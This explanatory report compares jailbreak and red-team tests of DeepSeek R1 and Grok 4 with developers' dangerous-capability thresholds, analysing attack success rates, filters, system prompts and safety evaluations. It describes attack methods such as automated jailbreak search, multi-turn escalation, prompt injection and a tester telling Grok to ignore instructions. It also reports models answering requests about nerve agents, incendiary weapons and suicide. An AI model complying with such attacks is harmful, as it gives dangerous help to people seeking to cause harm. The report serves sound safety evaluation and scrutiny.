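# Jailbreak tests of DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 as evidence of risk

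## What do a jailbreak test and a dangerous-capability threshold each measure?

A jailbreak test measures how often an AI language model answers harmful requests designed to get past its defences. In 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered all 50 of the harmful requests they tried. Later that year, other security firms reported that xAI's Grok 4 gave harmful answers to most of their attacks.

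Many readers took these figures as a measure of how dangerous the two models were. Developers of the most capable models judge danger differently, by asking whether a model is capable enough, in a field such as biology, to seriously help someone planning mass harm. A model can be easy to talk into answering and still have little to offer such a person, so a count of answers may not bear on the developers' question at all.

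### How a model comes to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict text from web pages and books, and it picks up much of what they contain, including dangerous knowledge. At the end of this stage, it has no settled habit of refusing requests. Refusals come from later training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

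*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 for safety. The company collected 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines, and trained a separate model to tell the two apart. During reinforcement learning, that model scored R1's replies to safety-related prompts, including the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Another model, trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, scored helpfulness on other prompts. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training against such scores may teach a model to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Most of the earlier reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic.

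Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An unusually worded request may not trigger a refusal, and the model can then use that knowledge to answer. Developers therefore add other safeguards to stop the model from giving harmful help. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on that model, describes several.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or business customer places before the user's messages. xAI put a refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt. Under the policy, the model should decline requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm to others, such as through violent crime, fraud or hacking, with particular emphasis on cyber weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The policy also includes a warning about jailbreaks. According to xAI, these instructions greatly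 reduced the rate at which Grok 4 answered harmful requests.

The policy depends on clear intent because a model has little information beyond the text of the conversation, where malicious and curious requests often look the same. A model that refuses too much is also useless to honest biologists. xAI reported in a 2026 post that a later model, Grok 4.6, was the only system in one test to score above 50% both on refusing disguised hazardous tasks and on completing routine biological work.

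Filters are programs separate from the model that inspect the conversation. An input filter blocks a request before the model can answer it, and an output filter checks the reply. xAI runs input filters on Grok 4 for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. On its own service, DeepSeek screens conversations for risky words and has a second model review the ones that match. Guo and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, rate R1's safety as "moderate" without this system and much higher with it.

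The last layer is account monitoring. A company that runs its own service can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, which may limit the harm after the model has given an answer it should have withheld. For example, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes how the company monitors Grok's public exchanges on the social network X so that it can respond quickly to signs of risk.

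### What an attack success rate counts

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request that its safeguards should block. The attacker may disguise the purpose of the request or hide the request inside a harmless-looking task. Where a service lets business customers write their own system prompt, the attacker can put the jailbreak there instead of in an ordinary message. xAI tested Grok 4 against both kinds of attack. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. The Cisco team did this with an algorithm, and put the total cost of its assessment at less than $50.

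Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of tested harmful requests for which an attack got an answer that the testers judged harmful. Cisco counted a request as a success when its algorithm found a jailbreak for it. A rate calculated this way doesn't show how many attempts each request took.

The number also depends on which requests the testers choose and how they judge the replies. Cisco drew its 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks and defences. HarmBench has seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation, and a success in any category counts the same. Cisco used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks, so its count depended on whether the model had complied. A reply could count even if it was inaccurate or repeated information available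 in any library.

xAI publishes a related figure, which it calls the answer rate: the share of requests that Grok 4 answered when it should have refused. The company calculated it on thousands of harmful requests of its own in six languages, both with jailbreaks and without. Without jailbreaks, the answer rate shows how the model treats people who ask for harmful help openly. That is a milder test than an attack success rate, which assumes that the person asking is trying to get round the safeguards.

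### What a threshold marks

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve companies, including xAI. The policies typically combine thresholds with security against theft of the model, limits on what users can get from it, and conditions under which the company will halt a release.

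In biology, a company might set its threshold at the point where a model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, which that person would almost certainly fail to do alone. Under the framework, ordinary safeguards are enough for a model below the threshold, but once a model crosses it, the company must add stronger ones before release, whether or not anyone has yet tried to misuse the model.

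A dangerous-capability threshold is meant to capture uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of people who attempted a dangerous task with books and a search engine would succeed, and that 20% would succeed if they also had the model's help. The uplift would be 15 percentage points. If the model only repeated what the books already said, about 5% would succeed either way, and the uplift would be close to zero however freely the model answered. xAI describes the same concern when it says that, without safeguards, advanced models "could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors".

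Refusals make ability hard to measure, since a model that declines a question may or may not know the answer. Developers therefore often run capability tests on a version of the model that does not refuse, as xAI did for Grok 4. In its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, urged Google DeepMind to publish such results, arguing that they come closer to a model's true capabilities. A jailbreak test has to leave the safeguards on because it tests those safeguards.

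Thresholds also have a weakness, because the companies write them and can rewrite them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The same review gave xAI and DeepSeek failing grades overall. A company's finding about a threshold does address what a model can do, but it is only as good as the threshold and the tests behind it.

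### R1, an open-weight model

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers set by training), run it and retrain it. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, then a leading OpenAI model, and put R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification. DeepSeek's app soon rose to the top of Apple's download chart and shares in the chip-maker Nvidia fell 17%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

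DeepSeek's website applies the company's filters in addition to R1's trained refusals. Because R1's weights are public, people can also run a downloaded copy, which has only the refusals unless whoever hosts it adds other safeguards. DeepSeek then has no user account to monitor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in protections.

DeepSeek published no finding about a dangerous-capability threshold when it released R1. The release note covered performance, licensing and a set of smaller models derived from R1. A safety report followed in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) covered it and noted the company's advice that developers who build on open models should add safeguards comparable to its own. The safety report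 measures how often R1 gives unsafe answers, in many languages and under jailbreak attacks, and concludes that the model alone is about as safe as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It does not address whether R1 would help someone trying to make a weapon.

Cisco had published another figure long before then, on 31 January, eleven days after R1's release. Two days later, Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test" and that DeepSeek's chatbot apparently had big holes in its safeguards. Cisco did not hide its commercial interest in the subject. It likened its method to the one in its AI Defense product, and its report recommended that businesses buy third-party protection.

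### Grok 4, a closed service

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 as a closed service. Users reach the model through xAI's apps or through an interface for business customers, and the weights stay with the company. Every request passes through systems that xAI controls, so it can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt for everyone at once.

Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Musk called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" at the launch event. He and his team did not mention that the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before and called itself "MechaHitler". They also did not release a model card, or system card, in which developers customarily report a new model's abilities, limits and dangers. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the missing card within a day and listed it among the reasons developers might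 hesitate to build on Grok (Willison, 2025).

A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. xAI did not answer her questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results seemed to call for additional safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but his question was the right one, because a capability test matters to outsiders mainly for what its results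 require the developer to do.

xAI's card is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. In it xAI reported that Grok 4's biology knowledge was well above its human expert baselines, and judged that with its safeguards in place the model presented a low overall risk of malicious use. Until then outsiders had Musk's claims about the model's intelligence, Hendrycks's assurance that tests existed, and whatever other people could find out by attacking the model. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, covered the launch in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* and referred its readers to an outside report on the model's lack of conventional guardrails. For six weeks the security firms' figures were the nearest thing to a public safety assessment of Grok 4, although the firms had set out to test its safeguards and not its ability to help anyone build a weapon.

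## What did the security firms' tests of DeepSeek R1 do and find?

Several security firms published tests of R1 within two weeks of its release. They agreed that its safeguards were weak, but their figures ranged from under 7% to 100%, largely because they counted different things. In the jailbreak test from DeepSeek's own safety report, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of questions without the company's filter and 4.3% with it.

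### Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania

The Cisco team came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought in 2024, and worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Its automated attack on the 50 HarmBench requests built on the team's earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which software writes many versions of a request, drops the unpromising ones and refines the rest. The team ran the same test on five other models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which, like R1, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

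The team set every model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which makes results easier to reproduce. Cisco called this "the most conservative setting", but it is conservative only in that an attacker can't benefit from random variation between replies. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* wrongly took the phrase to mean that the models were following their guardrails as strictly as possible. If a model's most likely reply to a jailbreak is harmful, it will give that reply every time at temperature 0.

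The table gives the share of the 50 requests for which the attack succeeded. Each request is worth two percentage points.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 of 50 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 of 50 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 of 50 | 36% |
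| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 of 50 | 26% |

Press reports give different attack success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ITPro gives 26%, the same as for o1-preview, while SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives rates between 36% and 96% for every model except R1 and o1. ITPro's lowest figure for the other three models is 64%, so the 36% must be Claude's. ITPro's breakdown by type of harm also fits an overall rate of 36%. It gives Claude a rate of 87.5% for cybercrime requests and an average of 26.24% for the other categories. If seven of eight cybercrime requests succeeded and 18 of 50 (36%) did overall, then 11 of the remaining 42 succeeded, which is 26.2%.

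Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is true of o1-preview and Claude, but Llama withstood only two more requests than R1, and a reader pointed out under the post that GPT-4o had not done much better either. R1 failed on every request in every category of harm, but Claude, one of the two most resistant models overall, did almost as badly on cybercrime.

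Cisco counted any "affirmative answer" as a success. Its post included no examples, although readers asked for some in the comments. Cisco also didn't specify in the post whether its team used R1 through DeepSeek's own service or a copy without the filter.

The largest omission in Cisco's post is how many of the 50 requests R1 would have answered without a jailbreak. The 100% success rate therefore does not separate those requests from the ones R1 answered only after the algorithm found a jailbreak. Fortune added to the confusion by reporting that the team had used 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, when the prompts were harmful requests and the algorithm supplied the jailbreaks.

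### Enkrypt AI's ratios

On the day Cisco's post appeared, the Boston company Enkrypt AI announced its own test results in a press release, *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025). Its main findings were that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, and 3.5 times more likely than o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to produce CBRN content. Enkrypt AI sells a platform that detects and removes threats in businesses' AI systems, and it recommended guardrails, monitoring and continuous testing to anyone using R1.

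Ratios between models' rates are hard to interpret without the rates themselves, which Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025) gives only for R1. Dividing R1's rates by the published ratios gives approximate rates for the other models.

| Type of test | R1 | o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (crime, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content) | 45% | about 4% | about 18% | about 7.5% |
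| CBRN | 13% | about 4% | about 6.5% | about 4% |
| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | about 17% | about 62% | about 31% |
| Toxic language | 6.7% | about 2.7% | about 1.5% | near zero |
| Biased output | 83% | similar to R1 | similar to R1 | about 28% |

The 11-fold difference in harmful content is a large gap, between 45% and roughly 4%. The CBRN gap looks smaller in absolute terms, since R1 produced the material in 13% of attacks and the two best models in about 4%, a ratio of 3.5. Enkrypt AI did not say how many prompts it used in any category. When the comparison model fails so rarely, a few more failures by that model could change the ratio considerably.

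The testers also used different methods for different rows. For harmful content, they placed the request inside a story or used a prompt that adapted to the model's replies. For CBRN, Enkrypt AI describes only asking the model undisguised malicious questions. The 13% may therefore be closer to the rate at which the model answers undisguised requests than to an attack success rate. It doesn't conflict with Cisco's 100%, because Cisco kept searching until something worked and counted each request once.

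The CBRN label is also misleading. Enkrypt AI defined the test as covering graduate-level "Chemical, Biological, and Cybersecurity related content", so the test included hacking and left out radiological and nuclear weapons. The one sample it printed explains how a long-known chemical agent damages DNA, but not how to make or use it. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* acknowledged that scientists had understood this chemistry for years, but still treated the reply as a potential biosecurity threat.

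The samples for other categories are similarly mild. One is an article about how extremist groups recruit, which R1 presented as a guide to countering their tactics, though Computer Weekly described it as a "persuasive" recruitment blog for a terrorist group. Companies have good reason not to publish dangerous replies, so the samples may understate what R1 produced. But outsiders cannot check the unpublished replies, and the published ones do not show R1 giving anyone a capability they lacked.

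Enkrypt AI also did not test whether the answers were correct. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), a summary on its website, lists the risks in a framework from the US standards agency NIST and marks "confabulation", the production of confident falsehoods, as not tested. The company's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, nevertheless told Computer Weekly that people with "biochemical warfare ambitions" could exploit R1's weaknesses. A count of answers of unknown accuracy cannot support that claim about uplift.

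### Other tests in early 2025

Six more companies, all sellers of security products or services, reported similar weaknesses. KELA said on 27 January that it had jailbroken R1 "across a wide range of scenarios", according to Fortune (2025). Palo Alto Networks obtained instructions for a crude incendiary weapon, and Wallarm extracted details of how DeepSeek had trained its models. HiddenLayer judged R1 less secure than other modern models and also objected to its data handling and censorship. The head of Adversa AI complained in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* that many of the methods that worked had "been publicly known for years". Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* was less critical, and found that R1 passed an average of 53.5% of tests across 39 categories.

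Researchers who don't sell security products also found R1 easy to manipulate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, found that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. Its researchers then had R1 write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta. *Illusory Safety* (2025), by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, described the guardrails of R1 as "illusory and easily removed", along with those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which are closed models that customers could fine-tune.

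### DeepSeek's own evaluation

DeepSeek published the most detailed figures on R1's safeguards in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added detail on safety in response to the journal's reviewers. The company had an interest in a good result, but some of its figures are as bad for R1 as any the security firms published.

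DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the filter it uses on its own service. When a user's message matches the filter's list of risky words, V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, checks the reply against eleven standards to decide whether the service should withdraw it. The standards cover drugs, weapons and cybercrime, but also profanity, stock market predictions and compliance with local policies.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions. The topics range from gambling and marriage ethics to violence and cybercrime, and none is specifically about CBRN weapons. GPT-4o graded each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and DeepSeek says human graders agreed with its grades on more than 95% of a sample. An answer counted as safe if it was relevant and acknowledged the ethical risks. DeepSeek then repeated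 the test with jailbreak instructions added to the questions. It picked these instructions at random from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
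| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |

Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o on plain questions, which fits DeepSeek's description of its safety as moderate. When the questions came with jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o, and it was the only model that refused less often than it had on plain questions. The comparison somewhat favors R1's rivals, because DeepSeek could remove its own filter but had to test other companies' models with whatever protections surrounded them.

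DeepSeek also wrote that R1 did "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but this was due to the filter. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions with the filter and 28.9% without it. The unfiltered rate was the highest of any model in the comparison.

The results on HarmBench, the source of Cisco's requests, support the same conclusion. DeepSeek ran it and five other public benchmarks, scoring each model out of 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. On HarmBench, R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it, against 72.7 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score to copyright, because R1 would write out song lyrics on request, but it published no breakdown by category. When DeepSeek judged only the final answer and not the written reasoning, R1 without the filter scored 58.0, so in many cases the unsafe material was only in the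 reasoning.

In a further test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and 85.9% with it.

The filter worked mostly by refusing. R1 with the filter refused 87.3% of questions with jailbreaks, and its refusals on plain questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. The unsafe rate was lower with jailbreaks than without them, perhaps because the wording of the jailbreaks matched the filter's list of risky words.

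A determined attacker might succeed more than 4.3% of the time. The commentary *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, on a website run by the journal's publisher, calls DeepSeek's safety evaluation thorough but objects that it is "all static testing". DeepSeek assembled its jailbreaks in advance, whereas Cisco's algorithm adapted its attack to the model. A message that contained none of the listed words would also skip the second check. DeepSeek reported no test of the filter against attackers who adjust to it, so the 4.3% is best read as the filter's performance against known jailbreaks.

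In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning could make those plans more workable. This warning comes closer to addressing uplift than anything in the firms' reports, but DeepSeek included no measurement of it.

### Did R1's training weaken its refusals?

As a possible explanation for its result, Cisco wrote that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" R1's safety mechanisms. The methods it named were reinforcement learning, having the model check its own reasoning, and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

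The test gave no direct evidence that R1's training had weakened its refusals, as ITPro pointed out. Cisco compared six finished models that differ in their data, their size and the protections around them, so it could not attribute R1's result to any one step in training. Distillation is an especially unlikely cause. According to Cisco, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models out of the large one, so it came after the large model's training and could not have damaged that model's refusals.

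DeepSeek's figures provide a better comparison because R1 and V3 started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Under attack, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for V3 alone. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. Something in R1's later training evidently left it easier to jailbreak than V3.

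Two explanations remain. Training for reasoning may have made the model less likely to refuse, as Cisco proposed, or DeepSeek may have done too little safety training. Cisco's own vice-president for AI products, DJ Sampath, leaned towards the second. He told *WIRED*, as quoted by TweakTown, that DeepSeek's investment "has perhaps not gone into thinking through" the safeguards a model needs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also calls R1's weakness unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training.

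The low rates for o1 suggest that a reasoning model can be hard to jailbreak, but DeepSeek suspects that many of o1's refusals come from an external filter. A direct test would be to run the same attack on R1 after each stage of its training. DeepSeek kept the intermediate versions and published coding scores for them, but reported safety results only for the finished model.

In 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers also got past the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 98% to 100% of attempts, and that a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

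## What did the tests of Grok 4 do and find?

Outside testers found in July 2025 that Grok 4 readily answered harmful requests, and one security firm reported that it obeyed hostile instructions more than 99% of the time. In August, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 1% or less of the company's own set of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. Both results can be accurate because the testers used Grok 4 under very different conditions. The best-documented difference is the system prompt. Grok 4 resisted fewer than 1% of one firm's safety attacks with no system prompt and almost 99% with a short one.

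### Direct requests on 10 and 11 July

A new member of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, ran the earliest of these tests to use plain requests. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes how the tester asked the model for harmful material on 10 and 11 July, within two days of its launch. The requests concerned nerve agents, an illegal opioid, nuclear weapons, plague bacteria, extremist propaganda and suicide. Grok 4 complied with every request described in the post, often at length.

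The tester deliberately avoided role play, gradual escalation and other sophisticated jailbreak techniques. At most, the tester told Grok 4 to ignore extraneous instructions and added a weak claim that the request was educational. The post concludes that "there is no jail to break out of", but some of the requests were less direct than this suggests, such as the one that produced advice on suicide without mentioning suicide.

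Grok 4 shows its users a summary of its reasoning. In several cases the summary described the request as dangerous or illegal, but the model answered anyway. The tester inferred that Grok 4 could recognise a harmful request but had little tendency to refuse it. Later evidence supports this, since a few lines of instructions were enough to make the model refuse.

The tester gave examples but did not say how many requests Grok 4 refused or how often each one worked, and did not check whether the instructions were correct. The tester called the answer on nuclear weapons "not very actionable". The tests did not cover malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons. The tester still wrote that nothing would reasonably stop Grok 4 from assisting with advanced biological weapons at a high skill level, but this was a guess about the subject that matters most to a dangerous-capability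 threshold.

The tester probably used xAI's consumer app, since the post mentions a $30 price and describes Grok searching X while answering. If so, the model was running with xAI's own system prompt at the time, which did not stop it from answering.

On 15 July the tester added that xAI had introduced simple keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm requests. The filters blocked some queries but none of the methods in the post. By the next day the tester had spoken to a member of xAI's safety staff and had seen no further changes. xAI was also editing Grok 4's system prompt that week for a different reason. Nolan quotes the company as saying it had "tweaked the prompts" because Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own and repeating a meme about its name that it had found online.

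### NeuralTrust's multi-turn attack

NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells security software for AI systems, attacked Grok 4 between 9 and 11 July. Its researchers steered a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several messages, none of which looked harmful on its own. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) reports that they obtained instructions for an improvised incendiary weapon in 67% of attempts, an illegal stimulant in 50% and a toxin in 30%. They worked by hand through xAI's interface for business customers, with no system prompt. They counted an attempt as a success when the model gave step-by-step instructions that matched the target, so the rates do not measure whether the instructions would have worked.

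Pignati does not give the number of attempts. The percentages could come from as few as three attempts at the first target, two at the second and ten at the third. If NeuralTrust made the same number of attempts at each target, it made at least 30 at each. Two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%, so with so few attempts the apparent ranking of the three targets would mean nothing.

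The company's comparison with another model is also unsound. A table on the page, which NeuralTrust last updated in October 2026, compares Grok 4's 30% to 67% with 10% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is labelled "hardened", which suggests that GPT-4o had protective instructions, while Grok 4 had none. Elsewhere on the page, Pignati writes that Microsoft researchers had attacked several older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with one of the two techniques NeuralTrust used, and had succeeded ten times out of ten. By that comparison, Grok 4 was no easier to break than those older models.

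NeuralTrust's first messages were too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards, so the team had to start again more subtly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. Grok 4 therefore resisted some requests in its first two days, even without a system prompt. This contradicts the forum tester's claim that the model had no meaningful guardrails, but it is consistent with guardrails that worked on some wordings and failed on others.

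### SplxAI's three levels of system prompt

The figure of 99% comes from SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for businesses and sells a tool that strengthens their system prompts. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (14 July 2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios, which the company ran on Grok 4 at three levels of protection. The first level had no system prompt. The second had a short prompt for a finance chatbot, of the kind an ordinary software company might write. For the third, SplxAI's tool rewrote that prompt to resist attacks. The scores are the percentage of tests that the model passed.

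| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* reported that with light prompting "success rates jumped to 90%". This figure is Grok 4's security score, so it means that the model withstood about nine attacks in ten, although the wording could suggest that the attacks succeeded more often.

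The business alignment column helps show what the other two can measure. SplxAI describes this test as checking whether a chatbot follows the company's brand and policies and stays within its intended scope. Without a system prompt, a model has no brand, policy or scope to follow, so both models scored zero, and any other model probably would have too. The score therefore depends mainly on whether someone has written instructions for the chatbot.

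The security column may have a milder form of the same problem. SplxAI reports that Grok 4 with no system prompt "leaked restricted data" and obeyed hostile instructions in over 99% of prompt injection attempts, in which an attacker plants instructions meant to override the ones the model is supposed to follow. SplxAI does not explain what data was restricted, or which instructions the attacks overrode when the model had been given none. Scores on the rubric do differ somewhat between models, since GPT-4o scored 33.78 with no system prompt. But the 99% is the rate at which Grok 4 obeyed planted instructions, not the share of dangerous questions it answered.

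The safety score of 0.42 is closer to that. SplxAI does not publish the safety tests or say who or what graded the replies, but it does describe one case in which a jailbreak that had been circulating online for more than a year got Grok 4 to give violent instructions on the company's third test run. A model that is vulnerable to an attack this old has had little training against known jailbreaks, whatever its exact score.

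For the bottom row of the table, SplxAI's tool collects the attacks that got through, rewrites the system prompt and tests again until the model resists those same attacks. A score of 100 is therefore little evidence that the model would resist new ones, and SplxAI reports no test on new attacks. The basic prompt is the fairer test, and it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. SplxAI also gives no prompted scores for GPT-4o, so readers can't tell from the table whether Grok 4 gains more from instructions than other models do.

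SplxAI wrote for businesses that want to offer Grok 4 to their customers. Such a business controls the system prompt, and its customers can't remove it. But someone who buys access to the business interface to misuse the model can write any system prompt or leave it empty. The first row of the table is the relevant one for this kind of user, unless xAI adds its own instructions or filters.

### Promptfoo's average across 39 categories

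Promptfoo ran more than 1,600 test messages against Grok 4 in July. In its *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025), the model passed an average of 28.2% of tests across 39 categories. R1 had passed 53.5% in Promptfoo's tests earlier that year, which also used 39 categories. If the two sets of tests were alike, Grok 4 had weaker safeguards than R1, which Cisco had jailbroken on every request.

Promptfoo also groups the categories into four areas, and prints two sets of pass rates for them that disagree.

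| Area | Failed tests | Pass rate, first set | Pass rate, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and access control | 72 | 50% | 77% |
| Compliance and legal | 545 | 24% | 26% |
| Trust and safety | 378 | 24% | 31% |
| Brand | 218 | 39% | 66% |

The first set of rates is probably the right one. With those rates, the total of 1,213 failures implies about 1,700 tests and an overall pass rate of 29%, which matches the other figures in the report. With the second set, it implies more than 2,200 tests and a pass rate of about 46%.

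Grok 4's pass rate varied widely by category. It failed every test in two collections of prompt injections and passed only 11% of the tests on child exploitation, but it passed 64% of the tests in which the attacker uses repetition to try to extract a model's training data. The average gives profanity, political bias and overconfident advice each the same weight as weapons. The published category rates are all multiples of one forty-fifth, so most categories probably contain 45 tests, in which case a single reply changes a category's score by about two percentage points. Promptfoo does not state which system prompt it used, if any, which is an important omission given SplxAI's result.

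### xAI's own figures

xAI published its figures on 20 August. For the refusal tests in the Grok 4 model card, xAI wrote thousands of requests that show a clear intent to commit a crime and had another model judge whether Grok 4 correctly refused each one. The consumer apps do not let users write a system prompt, so xAI tested jailbreaks placed there only on the business interface.

The card includes two further tests of the model as an agent that can use tools and act over many steps. AgentHarm is a public set of malicious tasks for agents. AgentDojo tests whether malicious tools or users can hijack the model, diverting it from its assigned task to another, such as sending out private data. In the table, 0.01 means 1%.

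| Test | Business interface | Consumer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, answer rate | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.01 | not applicable |
| AgentHarm, answer rate | 0.14 | not reported |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 0.02 | not reported |

The zeros are rounded, so a rate of 0.00 could be anything below 0.5 per cent, or up to 14 answers to 3,000 requests.

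The AgentHarm figure is much worse than the others. Grok 4 went along with 14% of the malicious tasks even though xAI tested it without any attack; the benchmark also has a version with jailbreaks. xAI measured the 14% with the refusal policy in the system prompt and reports that the rate was higher without it.

xAI published a risk management framework on the same day. In it, xAI (2025) sets a condition for releasing a model, which is an answer rate below 1 in 20 on "restricted queries". These come from a separate set of questions on biology and chemistry that xAI developed with SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. The Grok 4 card gives no result for that set. Its near-zero rates come from the general crime requests, so they do not show whether Grok 4 met the company's own condition. The condition also leaves out whether the 1 in 20 applies with jailbreaks or without.

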